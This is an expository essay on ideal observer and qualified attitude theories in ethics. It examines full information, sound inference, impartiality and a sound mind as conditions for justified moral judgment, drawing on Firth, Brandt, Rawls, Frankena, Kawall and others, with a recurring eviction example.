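# Full information, sound reasoning, impartiality and sanity as conditions for justified moral judgment

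## What are the four conditions, and who proposed them?

A moral judgment is a judgment that some action, rule or person is right or wrong, good or bad. "It is always wrong to harm someone" is a moral judgment about conduct in general, and "I ought not to try to escape from prison" is one about a particular case. The prison example goes back to Socrates, whose friends offered to bribe his way out after an Athenian jury condemned him to death. According to Frankena's introductory textbook *Ethics* (1973), Socrates first said how anyone should approach such a question. They should follow the best reasoning and not their emotions, get the facts straight, keep a clear head, and set aside both popular opinion and what will happen to themselves. Later philosophers turned this kind of advice into a theory that a moral judgment is rationally justified if the person who makes it knows the facts, reasons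 soundly, gives equal weight to everyone's interests and is of sound mind.

Justification differs from truth. A magistrate who settles a custody case by tossing a coin may reach the just arrangement, but nobody would call the decision justified. A magistrate who studies the evidence carefully may make a justified decision that is still wrong because a witness lied convincingly. Rawls (1951) relies on this distinction in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. He requires a careful inquiry into the facts before a judgment counts because, he observes, a just decision comes about only by chance without one.

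For the most basic moral principles, it is less clear what truth would add to justification, and some philosophers do not clearly separate the two. Frankena calls a basic moral judgment "true", in quotation marks, if everyone who takes the moral point of view, thinks clearly and logically and knows all that is relevant agrees to it or eventually will. Short of that, he thinks a person may justifiably hold a judgment, and claim objective validity for it, at least as long as nobody who has made the same effort disagrees. Whether the judgment really is justified depends on everyone's scrutiny in the long run, which he says either never comes or comes only on the Day of Judgment.

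The theory's new defenders in the mid-twentieth century had to answer emotivism, the view that a moral judgment expresses the speaker's attitude for or against something and does not state a belief. The American emotivist Charles Stevenson therefore distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, illustrates the distinction with A, who maintains that abortion is wrong, and B, who maintains that it is not. On Stevenson's view, A and B may share all their factual beliefs and still disagree, because A is against abortion and B is not.

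If Stevenson is right, argument about the facts can end a moral dispute only if the dispute rests on a mistake. Harman points out that an emotivist can go further and hold that two people may differ in their moral attitudes even though neither has reasoned badly, failed to appreciate something, or judged from prejudice. In that case, no ground remains for saying that one is right and the other wrong.

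Part of the answer to emotivism is that attitudes, too, can be reasonable or unreasonable. In one of Frankena's examples, a man is angry with an acquaintance over an insult, and a friend shows him that the acquaintance never insulted him. If he stays angry anyway, his anger is irrational. In the other, an officer orders a private to close a door, and the private tells him it is already closed. It would be irrational for the officer to insist on the order. Emotions and commands usually rest on beliefs, so faults in those beliefs carry over to them. Even someone who thinks that moral judgments only express attitudes can therefore ask whether a given attitude would survive correction, and the four conditions specify what that correction would have to include. This shows that some attitudes fail the test, but it does not fully answer Stevenson's challenge, because two opposed attitudes might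 both pass.

### The conditions in plain words

Take a housing officer who has to judge whether it is right to evict a tenant who has fallen behind with the rent.

Full information is knowledge of all the non-moral facts that bear on the judgment. A non-moral fact is one that can be stated without calling anything right, wrong, good or bad. Examples are how much the tenant owes, why she owes it and where she would sleep next week. The officer fails this condition if he does not know that the bank mislaid her last two payments. The encyclopedia entry *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* explains that the restriction to non-moral facts keeps the theory from being circular. Nobody learns anything from the claim that an act is right if a being who already knows all the moral facts would approve of it.

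Sound inference means drawing only conclusions that the facts support, by logic and probability. The officer fails this condition if he remembers two late payers who wrecked their flats and concludes that this tenant will certainly wreck hers.

Impartiality means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. The officer is not impartial if he spares the tenant because she is his cousin but would have evicted a stranger in the same position.

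A sound mind, or sanity, is freedom from mental states that distort judgment. The officer fails this condition if he signs the order under the delusion that the tenants are plotting to kill him. Philosophers disagree about which states count, and several who wrote about the ideal judge said little more than that he is "normal".

Passing one test does not guarantee passing another. The officer with the deluded fear may have a complete file, and the officer who favours his cousin may reason without error.

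### How the list took shape

The idea that a moral judge must correct for his own position is about two centuries older than emotivism. David Hume noticed that people change their language when they moralise. A man who calls someone his enemy or rival speaks for himself and from his own circumstances, but if he calls the same person vicious or depraved, he expects his whole audience to agree. To earn that agreement, he "must choose a point of view, common to himself with others", in a passage Frankena quotes. Frankena thinks Hume could have added that the speaker must claim that anyone else who takes up this point of view and reviews the relevant facts will reach the same conclusion. This addition joins information to impartiality as a condition.

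Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* reconstructs Adam Smith's account of how people might come to occupy such a point of view. We approve of another person's feeling when we imagine ourselves in his situation and find that we would feel much the same. Others judge us the same way, and we learn to see ourselves as they do. But we discover that real onlookers are unreliable, since some do not know the facts and others have a stake in the matter. Because we want to deserve praise and not merely receive it, we imagine an onlooker with neither fault and judge our conduct as this "fair and impartial spectator" would. Seeing ourselves as others do also calms us, because our passions look less forceful when we see them reflected in other people. Smith's spectator therefore knows the relevant facts, has no special connection with either party and is fairly calm, and he acquires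 these traits through ordinary social life.

An ideal observer is an imagined judge who meets the conditions perfectly and whose reactions determine or reveal what is right. Hume and Smith are clearly forerunners of ideal observer theory, but whether they held such a theory in the modern sense is controversial, as Kawall notes in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006). Kawall quotes Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, who gives a reason to think Hume wanted something more modest. People use moral judgments to coordinate with each other, and they cannot coordinate around the reactions of a being who knows so much more than they do that they cannot guess what it would feel.

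Rawls came to the subject from the theory of scientific method. He asked whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding between competing interests, and he compared ethics with inductive logic, the study of how far evidence supports a hypothesis. On this comparison, moral principles need something like data, and Rawls used the considered judgments of competent judges. He defined both "considered judgments" and "competent judges" at length.

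Rawls asks for no more than normal intelligence in a competent judge. The judge knows what an average intelligent person knows about the world and the consequences of common actions, as well as the facts of the case. He is also reasonable, by which Rawls means that he lets inductive logic guide his beliefs, looks for reasons on both sides, will reconsider his opinions, and tries to know his own prejudices and allow for them. Finally, he has sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict. He has experienced some of them himself, can imagine what the others mean to the people who have them, and appraises each as carefully as if it were his own.

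Rawls chose each quality because experience connects it with coming to know something or with deciding fairly between people. He contrasts this with ideologies, which reserve moral competence for a race, a class or an institution because of features that have no known link with knowledge. He also refuses to define competent judges by their verdicts or the principles they accept. He wants to support principles by showing that competent judges decide as if they were following them, and this support would be worthless if following those principles were what made a judge competent.

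A competent judge can still sometimes judge badly, so Rawls also restricts which judgments count. The judge must not fear punishment for the decision or stand to gain from it. The conflict must be an actual one, preferably of a familiar kind, and all parties must have had a fair chance to state their side. The judge must feel certain, and must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle. The judgment must also be stable, meaning that other competent judges have decided similar cases the same way. If a third of the judges decide one way, a third the opposite way and a third cannot decide, none of their verdicts counts as a considered judgment. Rawls therefore selects the cases in which competent judges agree, without showing that they agree in general.

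A year later Firth, in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), took the qualities of a good judge to their limit. His ideal observer is omniscient about non-moral facts, omnipercipient, disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and in all other respects normal. Omnipercipience, Firth's term, is the power to imagine vividly every relevant event and experience. It goes beyond omniscience because a judge might know exactly how many people a famine will kill without being able to picture what starving is like. Firth accepted that any plausible account of such a being would be a "partial description of God", a phrase Ben-Moshe quotes when objecting that the observer has lost touch with human sensibilities. Firth's claim is about how such an observer would react if it existed, so it doesn't require that one exist.

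Richard Brandt, who would later propose several versions of the idea himself, described the attractions of Firth's theory in a 1955 article. One merit he lists, in the passage that Kawall reproduces, is that the theory explains why people facing a moral decision value advice from those who are knowledgeable, impartial and consistent, and why they give up earlier opinions that they trace to self-interest or ignorance. Brandt also claimed two advantages over emotivism. Firth's theory can give a satisfactory account of what makes a fact relevant to a moral question, and it can explain why a person's moral judgment sometimes differs from what he happens to like. For example, a woman who resents a rival's promotion can sincerely judge that it was fair. An emotivist needs to explain how this is possible, whereas on Firth's view her judgment was never about her resentment.

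Brandt's first formula, in *Hopi Ethics* (1954), is much shorter than Firth's list. He suggested that to call an act wrong is to say that one would feel obligated not to do it if one were "normal, impartial, and fully informed". Harman quotes the formula and notes that Brandt gave it up in *Ethical Theory* (1959). That book used what Brandt called the qualified attitude method. An attitude qualifies as a basis for moral judgment if it is informed, is impartial, is not the product of an abnormal state of mind, and fits into a consistent and general set of principles.

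In a lecture four years later, *Moral Philosophy and The Analysis of Language*, Brandt (1963) separates impartiality from the other three conditions. He proposes that a policy or preference is rational for a person if the person would adopt it in a normal frame of mind, with all available relevant knowledge vividly in view and without any logical mistake. He brings in concern for others separately, when he asks which rules a rational person with a normal degree of altruism would want in people's consciences or in the law. He accepts the awkward result that it may be rational for someone to support a moral rule and also to do what it forbids.

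Frankena reached a similar division in a different way. He writes that someone who wants to justify a moral judgment must be free, impartial, willing to universalise, conceptually clear and informed about all possibly relevant facts. To universalise a judgment is to accept it for everyone in a relevantly similar situation, including oneself. Frankena sets nearly the same requirements for nonmoral judgments, such as the judgment that knowledge is good in itself, and adds that the person making them should be "calm" and "cool". These qualities therefore cannot be what makes a judgment a moral one.

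According to Frankena, a person takes the moral point of view if their reasons for a judgment are facts about how actions, motives or people affect the lives of sentient beings, and if, when judging their own conduct, they consider the others it affects. He prefers this to the view that willingness to universalise is enough, because a prudent egoist may be willing to recommend prudence to everybody. He finds more merit in a proposal by Kurt Baier, who required that a person not be egoistic, act on principle, be willing to universalise the principle and consider the good of everyone alike.

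### How the lists compare

| Author | Facts | Reasoning | Impartiality | State of mind | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, as Ben-Moshe reads him | The relevant facts | No separate requirement | No particular connection with either party | Calmer passions | Sympathy through imagination |
| Rawls, 1951 | Common knowledge and the facts of the case | Inductive logic, reasons on both sides, an open mind | Equal care for each interest; no personal gain | No fear of the consequences; awareness of one's own biases | Normal intelligence, felt certainty, stability across judges |
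| Firth, 1952 | All non-moral facts | Consistency | Disinterestedness | Dispassionate and otherwise normal | Omnipercipience |
| Brandt, *Hopi Ethics*, 1954 | Full information | No separate requirement | Impartiality | Normal | Reference to the speaker |
| Brandt, *Ethical Theory*, 1959 | Information | Consistent principles | Impartiality | No abnormal state of mind | General principles |
| Brandt, 1963 | All available relevant knowledge | No logical mistake | A normal degree of altruism, as a separate matter | A normal frame of mind | Vividness |
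| Frankena, 1973 | All possibly relevant facts | Logic and conceptual clarity | Impartiality | Clear-headed and free | Willingness to universalise; reasons that concern sentient lives |

None of these authors gives exactly this list of four conditions, which is a composite. Knowledge of the facts is the only requirement they all state in similar terms, though the amount required ranges from what an average person knows to everything. Sound inference gets the least attention. Smith and the early Brandt leave it out, perhaps because they took it for granted, and Firth asks only for consistency, which a judge could satisfy while drawing poorly supported conclusions from good evidence.

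Firth, Rawls and Brandt require different kinds of impartiality. Firth's observer has no interests of his own in the matter. Rawls's judge imagines everyone's interests as his own. Brandt's 1963 altruist cares about other people to a normal degree, which may be less than he cares about himself. Only Rawls's requirement comes close to giving equal interests equal weight.

Firth and Brandt require the judge to be in a "normal" state of mind, and Frankena requires a "clear-headed" one. Rawls has no test of sanity. He relies mainly on the judge's circumstances, excluding situations in which fear or self-interest would interfere with the judgment.

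Harman gives nearly the full list, but as faults to be excluded. He asks what it would take for two conflicting moral judgments both to be correct, and he rules out any judgment that rests on factual mistakes, a failure to appreciate the facts, incorrect reasoning, or "anything else that might distort someone's judgment". In applying the idea to emotivism, he adds prejudice and bias. His catch-all phrase illustrates how the sound-mind condition, in practice, often covers distortions the other conditions miss.

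### Meaning, standard and test

Philosophers have used these lists for different purposes. The boldest use is to explain what moral words mean. On Firth's analysis, which Ben-Moshe quotes, to apply a moral term to something is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. "Abortion is wrong" would then mean roughly that any ideal observer would disapprove of abortion. Brandt's 1954 formula is also a claim about meaning, but it differs importantly in containing the word "I".

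When A and B argue about abortion, the analysis in *Hopi Ethics* takes A to mean that she herself would feel obligated not to have an abortion if she were normal, impartial and fully informed, and B to mean that she herself would feel no such obligation under the same conditions. Both statements may be true, even though A and B believe they are contradicting each other. Harman finds this implausible, and he traces the objection to Stevenson. Such an analysis would include the conditions of informed and impartial judgment but fail to account for the disagreement they were supposed to help settle.

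Firth called an analysis relativistic if it depends essentially on egocentric words such as "I", "me", "this" and "now". His own is absolutist in the sense that it contains none. When A says that any ideal observer would disapprove of abortion and B denies it, they are talking about the same class of imagined beings, so they cannot both be right. His analysis is also dispositional in that it concerns how an observer would react, much as calling a glass fragile concerns what would happen if someone dropped it. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the combination on the ground that it allows for real moral disagreement, which is often difficult for theories that tie moral truth to somebody's mental states.

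Because Firth's analysis refers to any ideal observer, A's claim is false if some ideal observers would disapprove of abortion and others would approve. The claim that any ideal observer would approve is then false too. The analysis makes A and B contradict each other, but it cannot by itself guarantee the agreement among ideal observers that a positive verdict requires. Brandt's early analysis does not require this agreement, because each speaker's judgment can be true of her own improved reactions whatever anyone else would feel, but it also does not guarantee that A and B contradict each other. The reference to the speaker would do little harm if everyone, once normal, impartial and informed, felt the same obligations. A defender of Brandt's analysis also need not say that contradictory judgments can both be right. As Harman points out, such a person can reply that A and B only appear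 to conflict.

A less ambitious use treats the conditions as a standard for which moral judgments are correct, without claiming that ordinary speakers have them in mind. People called things gold long before anyone could say what made a thing gold, and moral words might work the same way. Ben-Moshe attributes this use of the conditions to Brandt's *Ethical Theory* and adopts it himself. It avoids one obvious objection to Firth, that a competent English speaker can call something wrong without thinking of omniscient observers.

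By 1963 Brandt doubted that moral philosophy should start from the meaning of moral words. He complained that philosophers expected an analysis of ordinary language to tell them how to answer moral questions. He preferred to ask directly what a knowledgeable person in a normal frame of mind would choose or support. He was satisfied if this question was at least very similar to the ordinary question about duty, or captured whatever was clear and important in it.

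As a standard of correctness, the ideal observer's approval may be what makes an act right, or it may be good evidence that the act is right for some other reason, as an expert's opinion is evidence that a painting is genuine. Kawall defines ideal observer theories by the stronger claim that acts are right because the observer would approve of them. Kelley, in *Cognitive Naturalism in Metaethics*, similarly groups ideal observer and qualified attitude theories together as theories that explain moral truth through the responses people would have under rational constraints.

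Rawls's competent judge of 1951 does not fit this family well, because Rawls says he is not analysing the meaning of ethical terms. He looks for an "explication", a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them intelligently to the same verdicts that competent judges reach, case by case, without them. A critic can show that an explication fails only by producing a considered judgment that it contradicts or for which it gives no answer. Rawls treats the judges' verdicts as evidence for principles and presumes only that reasonable principles, if they exist, will be close to the ones he finds this way.

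People can also use the conditions to test their own judgments. Brandt thinks one of the main jobs of moral philosophy is to tell people how to find out which of their attitudes would survive knowledge and logic. Frankena says that when someone who claims to have met the conditions reaches a different conclusion, both parties should reconsider the question and check whether either of them missed a fact, confused a concept or failed to be impartial. If they find no such failure and still disagree, each may go on claiming to be right, since nobody fulfils the conditions perfectly and one of them may be mistaken. But both should stay tolerant and open to correction.

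A person who uses the test does not have to imagine being omniscient, though critics have often supposed so. Marilyn Friedman, for example, objects that a method of moral reflection is useless unless people can follow it. Kawall replies that an ideal observer theory is an account of what rightness is, not a particular method for finding out what is right. This seems correct, but it also means that people need other methods for most of the practical work. Friedman suggests talking to others, because a bias against the old or the disabled may be obvious to everyone except the person who has it. Kawall sees no reason why someone who accepts an ideal observer theory should not take that advice.

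## How much must the judge know, and how well must the judge reason?

### Why only non-moral facts

The theory avoids circularity by restricting the judge's information to non-moral facts. The housing officer's file therefore can't include a note with the words "evicting this tenant would be wrong", because a verdict copied from it would confirm nothing.

The restriction also excludes many everyday descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* discusses "thick" descriptions, such as calling someone callous, boorish or brave, which both describe and evaluate a person. An officer who writes that the landlord was callous has already judged him. He can write instead that the landlord changed the locks while the tenant was in hospital and laughed when she telephoned. If some thick descriptions can't be translated this way, the judge loses part of what ordinary people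 would say they know.

Non-moral facts need not be scientific. Kelley points out that if an omnipotent being punished extramarital sex with eternal torment, that fact would bear heavily on what a person ought to do, even if it were hard to verify. Kelley also applies the restriction to how the judge considers the facts. A theory cannot require the judge to consider them "properly" if that only means in whatever way leads to the right answer.

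### Firth's argument for omniscience

In ordinary life, people expect a judge to know only the relevant facts. Nobody thinks less of the officer's decision because he does not know the depth of Lake Baikal. Firth agreed that only some facts are relevant, but he argued that a definition of the ideal observer cannot contain the word "relevant" (argument quoted in Campbell 2018, *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*). He says that a fact is irrelevant to whether an act is right if an ideal observer would react to the act in the same way with or without knowing it. Defining the ideal observer as someone who knows the relevant facts would therefore be circular. Firth avoids the circle by giving the observer every non-moral fact. The irrelevant ones do no harm because, by his definition, they do not change the observer's reaction.

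The same problem arises in practice. Suppose one officer thinks the tenant's drinking bears on whether she should get another chance, and a colleague thinks it does not. They already disagree about ethics, so if either chose which facts went into the file, that person's moral view would shape the verdict before anyone had judged the case.

Firth's argument shows that a definition cannot take relevance for granted, but it does not show that the judge needs more than the relevant facts. Brandt suggested in 1955 that the observer needs only those facts that would change his reaction if he were vividly aware of them and were also disinterested, dispassionate and normal. To find these facts, we imagine an observer who has these qualities but no beliefs, give him true beliefs, and keep the ones that change his reaction.

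Firth replied that any fact will seem irrelevant to an observer who knows too little else. In his example, an observer knows that a man and a woman are not married but does not know that they are engaged. The observer's reaction does not change when he learns that the man has married someone else, because he does not realise that the man has broken a promise. Brandt's test would therefore class the wedding as irrelevant, although it plainly matters.

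Campbell repairs the test by varying what else the observer knows. The observer learns the facts, then forgets them one at a time, and repeats this for every possible order. A fact is relevant if forgetting it changes his reaction in at least one of those orders. In Campbell's example, a husband gives his wife lilies, which make her smile because they show that he cares and make her laugh because they remind her of a funny occasion. Either fact alone is enough to make the observer want the husband to give her flowers. If the observer forgets the smile first, his reaction stays the same because he still knows about the laugh. If he forgets the laugh first, his reaction changes when he then forgets the smile, so the smile is relevant. The laugh is relevant for the same reason.

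In symbols, let K be any set of non-moral facts that the observer might know, and let R(K) be his reaction to the act when he knows exactly those facts. A fact f is relevant if there is at least one K for which

R(K ∪ {f}) ≠ R(K),

where K ∪ {f} is K with f added. The man's wedding passes this test because it changes the reaction of an observer who already knows about the engagement.

The repair gives a non-circular definition of relevance, as long as we can describe the observer's other qualities without using the word. Nobody could carry out the test, since even thirty other facts make more than a billion possible sets of background knowledge. Campbell accepts this because he only wants to show that the definition is possible.

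But the repaired test may not reduce what the judge has to know by much. Suppose a neighbour has lied to the landlord, saying that the tenant sells drugs. The fact that the neighbour said this would change the reaction of an observer who did not know it was a lie, so it counts as relevant. Many other facts would matter to somebody ignorant enough to be misled by them. Campbell himself allows that all the facts may turn out to be relevant.

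Kelley's weaker demand doesn't require a list of relevant facts at all. The judge must consider enough facts that considering any further ones would not change the verdict. Kelley uses this idea to define what a person ought to do all things considered, but it works equally well for a moral judge. In the same symbols, K is enough if

R(K ∪ J) = R(K)

for every set J of further facts. The observer who does not know about the engagement fails, because learning about the engagement and the wedding together would change his reaction. The housing officer might pass with very few facts, for example that the tenant paid on time, that the bank mislaid the money and that it has now found it.

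Since J can be any set of further facts, it can be everything else there is to know. A judge who knows enough in Kelley's sense would therefore reach the same verdict if he were omniscient, provided that his reaction depends on what he knows and not on the order in which he learned it. So when a judge meets Kelley's weaker demand, it gives the same answer about what is right as a demand for omniscience would. A real officer can meet Kelley's demand, though he can't be omniscient. But he can never be certain that he has met it, because only someone who knew the remaining facts could rule out that they would change his verdict.

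Kelley accepts that some truths about what people ought to do may be unknowable. This is acceptable in an account of rightness but too demanding in an account of justification. If the tenant will inherit a fortune next week and nobody could have found this out, not knowing it doesn't make the officer's judgment unjustified. Brandt's 1963 requirement of all *available* relevant knowledge suits justification better, though it leaves open how long the officer must keep looking.

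### Knowing that someone suffers and imagining it

In a passage Campbell quotes, Firth defends his demand for omnipercipience by noting that moralists have often blamed crimes on a lack of imagination. People fail to treat strangers like brothers partly because they cannot picture a stranger's joys and sorrows as vividly as a brother's.

An officer may record accurately that the tenant and her asthmatic son will sleep in a car in freezing weather, while a colleague who has also imagined listening to the child wheeze at four in the morning sees the case differently. Campbell adds that imagining an event differs from imagining what it is like for the person who goes through it. He sees why imagining the person's experience might help moral understanding but doubts that imagining the event matters.

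Vivid imagination may not give a judge any further knowledge. If what a freezing night feels like is a fact that people can grasp only by experience or imagination, then an omniscient observer already grasps it, and omnipercipience is just part of omniscience. Campbell instead thinks that facts about how well someone's life is going are physical facts, which a completed neuroscience could describe without anyone imagining anything. Readers who doubt that experience is wholly physical have no reason to accept this, but Campbell has another argument that does not depend on it. He argues that once people care about someone, they can act well towards them on information alone. A friend of his loathes beetroot and may never have imagined enjoying it, yet still buys Campbell beetroot chips because he cares about him and knows that he likes them.

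Imagining other people's experiences also does not guarantee caring about them. Campbell notes that a vindictive observer could use a perfect grasp of those experiences to hurt people more effectively. This is awkward for Firth, who deliberately left love and compassion off his list because he thought they were valuable to a judge for the knowledge and disinterestedness that usually come with them. An observer could picture the night in the car in every detail, have no stake in the matter, and feel nothing. Richard Henson objected in 1956 that he saw no reason to suppose that Firth's observer would approve of people being happy. Firth can reply that his observer is otherwise normal, and that normal people who picture suffering vividly tend to mind it. Campbell finds that tendency psychologically plausible, but some people enjoy the misery of others. Firth's theory therefore depends heavily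 on what "normal" means.

### Can vividness mislead?

Later writers kept the demand for vividness. Brandt, for example, included it in the test of desires he called cognitive psychotherapy. In a passage that Loeb (1995) quotes, Peter Railton defines a person's good by what he would want for himself if "fully and vividly informed". This definition treats vividness as a way of being better informed. Critics object that a vivid picture can lead a judge away from the verdict the facts support.

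Suppose a man knows that one organ donor can save several patients, and he thinks it is right for a hospital to remove organs from dead people who agreed to it. Then he pictures the operation, with the saw going through the breastbone and the organs lying in steel bowls. He recoils and decides that the practice is wrong. His judgment has changed, although he has discovered no new fact and corrected no error.

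Strong feelings are also a poor guide to how accurately someone pictures a situation. According to *Two Kinds of Imaginative Vividness*, people usually feel more when they imagine what happens in a novel than when they imagine something to gain knowledge. For example, a fictional orphan can move a reader more than an accurate report about thousands of real orphans.

The best reply is that the man imagined too selectively, not too vividly. He pictured only the donor's body. Firth's observer would picture just as vividly a patient on dialysis, the call to say that a kidney has arrived, and the funeral if no call comes. This reply deals with many familiar distortions, in which a person who is nearby or photogenic crowds out others. It also gives real judges something practical to do, which is to put as much effort into imagining the people they find hard to picture as those they picture easily.

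It does not deal with all of them, because the man may imagine everyone equally vividly and still feel that the steel bowls settle the question. A defender who wants to discount his disgust as a distortion must explain why grief for the patient is not a distortion too. Firth's definition of relevance does not help, because it counts any fact that changes the observer's reaction as relevant. The defender has to rely on another condition, either that the observer is dispassionate or that he is of sound mind. The man himself can at least ask whether the picture has taught him a new fact to consider, such as that the staff handle bodies carelessly. If it has not, he has some reason to distrust the change in his reaction.

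### The parts of sound inference

A judge with good information can still draw the wrong conclusions from it. Sound inference covers deduction, probability, reasoning from ends to means, and consistency across similar cases. The housing officer can fail at any one of these while doing the others well.

An inference is deductively valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. If the officer argues that tenants who plan to disappear stop paying, and this tenant has stopped paying, so she plans to disappear, his reasoning is invalid because tenants also stop paying for other reasons.

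Valid deduction has limits in ethics. He can deduce that he should not evict her from the facts and the principle that nobody should lose a home through a bank's mistake, but he needs to get the principle from somewhere else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that anyone will ever have a moral theory that lets them confidently deduce the answer to every concrete case. People revise such theories when the implications seem wrong on reflection, and a theory that captures the complexity of moral life will contain principles that conflict with one another.

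Most of what the officer needs to know about the future is only probable. Suppose that 20 out of every 1,000 late payers wreck their flats, and that neighbours have complained about noise from 80 per cent of the wreckers but only 20 per cent of the others. The officer learns of a complaint about this tenant and concludes that she will probably wreck the flat. But among 1,000 late payers, neighbours would have complained about 16 wreckers and 196 others, so her chance of being a wrecker is 16 in 212, or about 7.5 per cent. The officer has mistaken the proportion of wreckers who attract complaints for the chance that a tenant with a complaint is a wrecker.

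Means-end reasoning connects what people intend with what they believe about how to achieve it. The philosopher John Broome holds that if you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary to it, you ought to intend the means. An officer who intends to keep the family housed, believes that only a repayment plan will do it, and refuses to agree to one violates this requirement. He can meet it either by agreeing to the plan or by giving up on keeping the family housed. The requirement concerns how his attitudes fit together, without telling him which ends to have. Campbell asks more of an ideal observer, who should desire each means in proportion to how efficiently it achieves the end.

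To be consistent, the officer must judge like cases alike. If he spares one tenant because the bank lost her payments and evicts another whose bank did the same, he must either point to a difference between the cases or change one of the verdicts, though consistency does not determine which one.

Omniscience makes some of these skills redundant. Anything that follows logically from non-moral facts alone is itself a non-moral fact, so an omniscient judge already knows it. He also doesn't need to estimate the chance that a tenant will wreck her flat if he knows whether she will. But the requirements on attitudes still apply. A judge could know which policy would keep the most families housed, want to keep families housed, and still prefer the policy that works worst. Campbell points out that such an observer would want people to do things that defeat the observer's own ends. An omniscient judge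 could also approve of an act on Monday and disapprove of an identical one on Tuesday, so Firth had good reason to list consistency separately.

Utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most well-being, would require far too much information for anyone to apply it by direct calculation to every choice. R. M. Hare, himself a utilitarian, therefore contrasted "archangels", who could reason that way, with "proles", who have to rely on a looser mixture of principles.

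Even a true and relevant fact can move a prole much further from the truth. Before the officer heard about the noise complaint, he might have known that only 2 per cent of late payers wreck their flats. After hearing about it and reasoning badly, he might put the figure at 80 per cent. Kelley therefore counts a judge as having considered the facts only if he has reasoned well about them. A judge has not finished if an invalid inference has affected the verdict, or if the verdict would change if he drew a further valid inference or spent more time on what he already knows.

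### Could anyone know what such a judge would think?

If what is right depends on the reactions of an omniscient observer, people may have no way of finding it out. Sayre-McCord's argument about coordination, which he offers on Hume's behalf without endorsing it, rests on this worry. Sayre-McCord adds, in the passage that Kawall quotes, that everyone is ignorant of the subtle and long-term effects of a person's character, so even people who tried hard would make different predictions. Linda Zagzebski adds that we can guess at the observer's response only as far as we think we can approach the observer's standpoint ourselves. She says that anyone can try to be impartial by effort alone, but it is much harder to imagine being omniscient and omnipercipient, let alone how we would then respond.

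Kawall first replies that other theories have the same difficulty. Utilitarians struggle to predict consequences, and followers of Kant struggle to decide which principles everyone could act on. Any plausible moral theory will leave people unsure of the answer in some cases.

Kawall then distinguishes predicting the observer's reaction from sharing the standpoint behind it. We can predict how a bat will behave without being able to echolocate. Our predictions only need to be reliably correct, and he thinks they often can be, because people can find the information that matters in most everyday cases. We can also give reasons for them. If a case involves torture, we can say that the observer will react against it as we do, and connect this with our reactions to other cases of suffering.

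A critic may answer that we can never be certain of the observer's reaction, or that even if we know it, we do not know that we know it. Kawall replies that most philosophers of knowledge no longer think knowledge requires certainty. Most also reject the principle that knowing something requires knowing that one knows it, because it starts an infinite regress in which one must also know that one knows that one knows it, and so on.

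Kawall also finds no reason to take seriously the possibility that the observer's reactions depend on facts nobody would think of, such as its view of a white lie changing with the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. Compassionate and honest people do not treat such facts as relevant. His example is Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for homeless people in New York in 1933, and there is no evidence that she took the motion of comets into account. If the ideal observer is virtuous as well as omniscient, the lives of such people are good evidence of what the observer would approve of.

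We cannot know some facts that matter, such as the hidden motives of an excellent liar or consequences that nobody could foresee. For these cases, Kawall distinguishes right acts from justified ones. An act is justified if it is appropriate for someone with that person's limited knowledge, as long as the ignorance is not their own fault. Praise and blame depend on whether the act is justified. In one of his examples, a man tries to poison a village by adding fluoride to its water, but happens to add the ideal amount and gives everyone stronger teeth. He has done the right thing by accident and deserves no praise.

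Kawall argues that Hume's standpoint, though more modest than the ideal observer's, is no easier to reach. A judge who takes it must consider how a person's character tends to affect those close to them, but people can conceal their character, and those close to a politician may include a whole nation. Two people who disagree about whether they have reached this standpoint are no better off than two who disagree about the ideal observer.

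These replies show that we can know something of the observer's reactions, but they are less convincing about how much. People learn to predict what bats will do by watching them and correcting mistaken predictions, but nobody has checked a prediction about an ideal observer. We are confident that the observer would condemn torture largely because we condemn it ourselves. We must already think that Dorothy Day was good to choose her as a model, and Kawall accepts that his virtuous observer needs a separate account of the virtues. He also assumes that hidden consequences rarely decide everyday cases. Whether that is true depends on how much weight the observer gives to the distant future, because the effects of even an ordinary eviction soon become impossible to trace. Ben-Moshe is also sceptical of some of Kawall's solutions and prefers Smith's spectator, whose standpoint people can build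 up from their experience of judging and being judged.

The objection therefore has little force against omniscience as part of an account of what makes acts right, but more against appealing to an omniscient judge to settle a dispute. Two people who disagree about abortion can each sincerely predict that such a judge would take their side.

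## What does giving equal weight to each party's interests require?

A judge can know all the facts and reason perfectly and still care about only one of the parties. A requirement of impartiality should exclude such a judge, but people use the word "impartiality" in several senses, and he would count as impartial in some of them.

### What people mean by impartiality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) describes an insane serial killer who picks his victims because they look like a certain celebrity. He is impartial about their jobs and religious beliefs, since neither affects whom he kills, but it would be absurd to call this moral impartiality. The entry draws on the philosopher Bernard Gert's analysis, in which a person is impartial in some respect towards a group if what they do in that respect does not depend at all on which members of the group it benefits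 or harms. We therefore need to specify towards whom and in what respect someone is impartial. A professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee may give each child the same care regardless of merit, choose among the candidates on merit alone, and still put her own children ahead of everyone else's.

People who ask a moral judge to be impartial usually mean one of four narrower requirements, and the housing officer can meet some of them without meeting the others.

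An officer has no stake in the outcome if he gains nothing from either verdict. Firth's observer and Smith's spectator are impartial in this way. But an officer with nothing to gain may also be indifferent to what happens to anyone in the case. Brandt objected to Firth that a purely disinterested being might not support any moral system.

Giving equal weight to each party's interests requires more than not knowing who the parties are. If a colleague blacks out the names in a case file before a judge reads it, the judge can't favor his cousin, but he can still follow a rule that landlords always win.

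He can also imagine himself in each position, as Rawls required of his competent judge. The political theorist Iris Marion Young denied that anyone can fully do this. She argued that if a person of one class, race or sex could completely adopt the point of view of another, their social positions would not really be different. The economist Amartya Sen, drawing on Adam Smith, suggests that a judge can partly remedy this by seeking out the views of many real people, including those who live far away and do not share the judge's assumptions. Even so, an officer who pictures both lives accurately may decide that the landlord's matters more.

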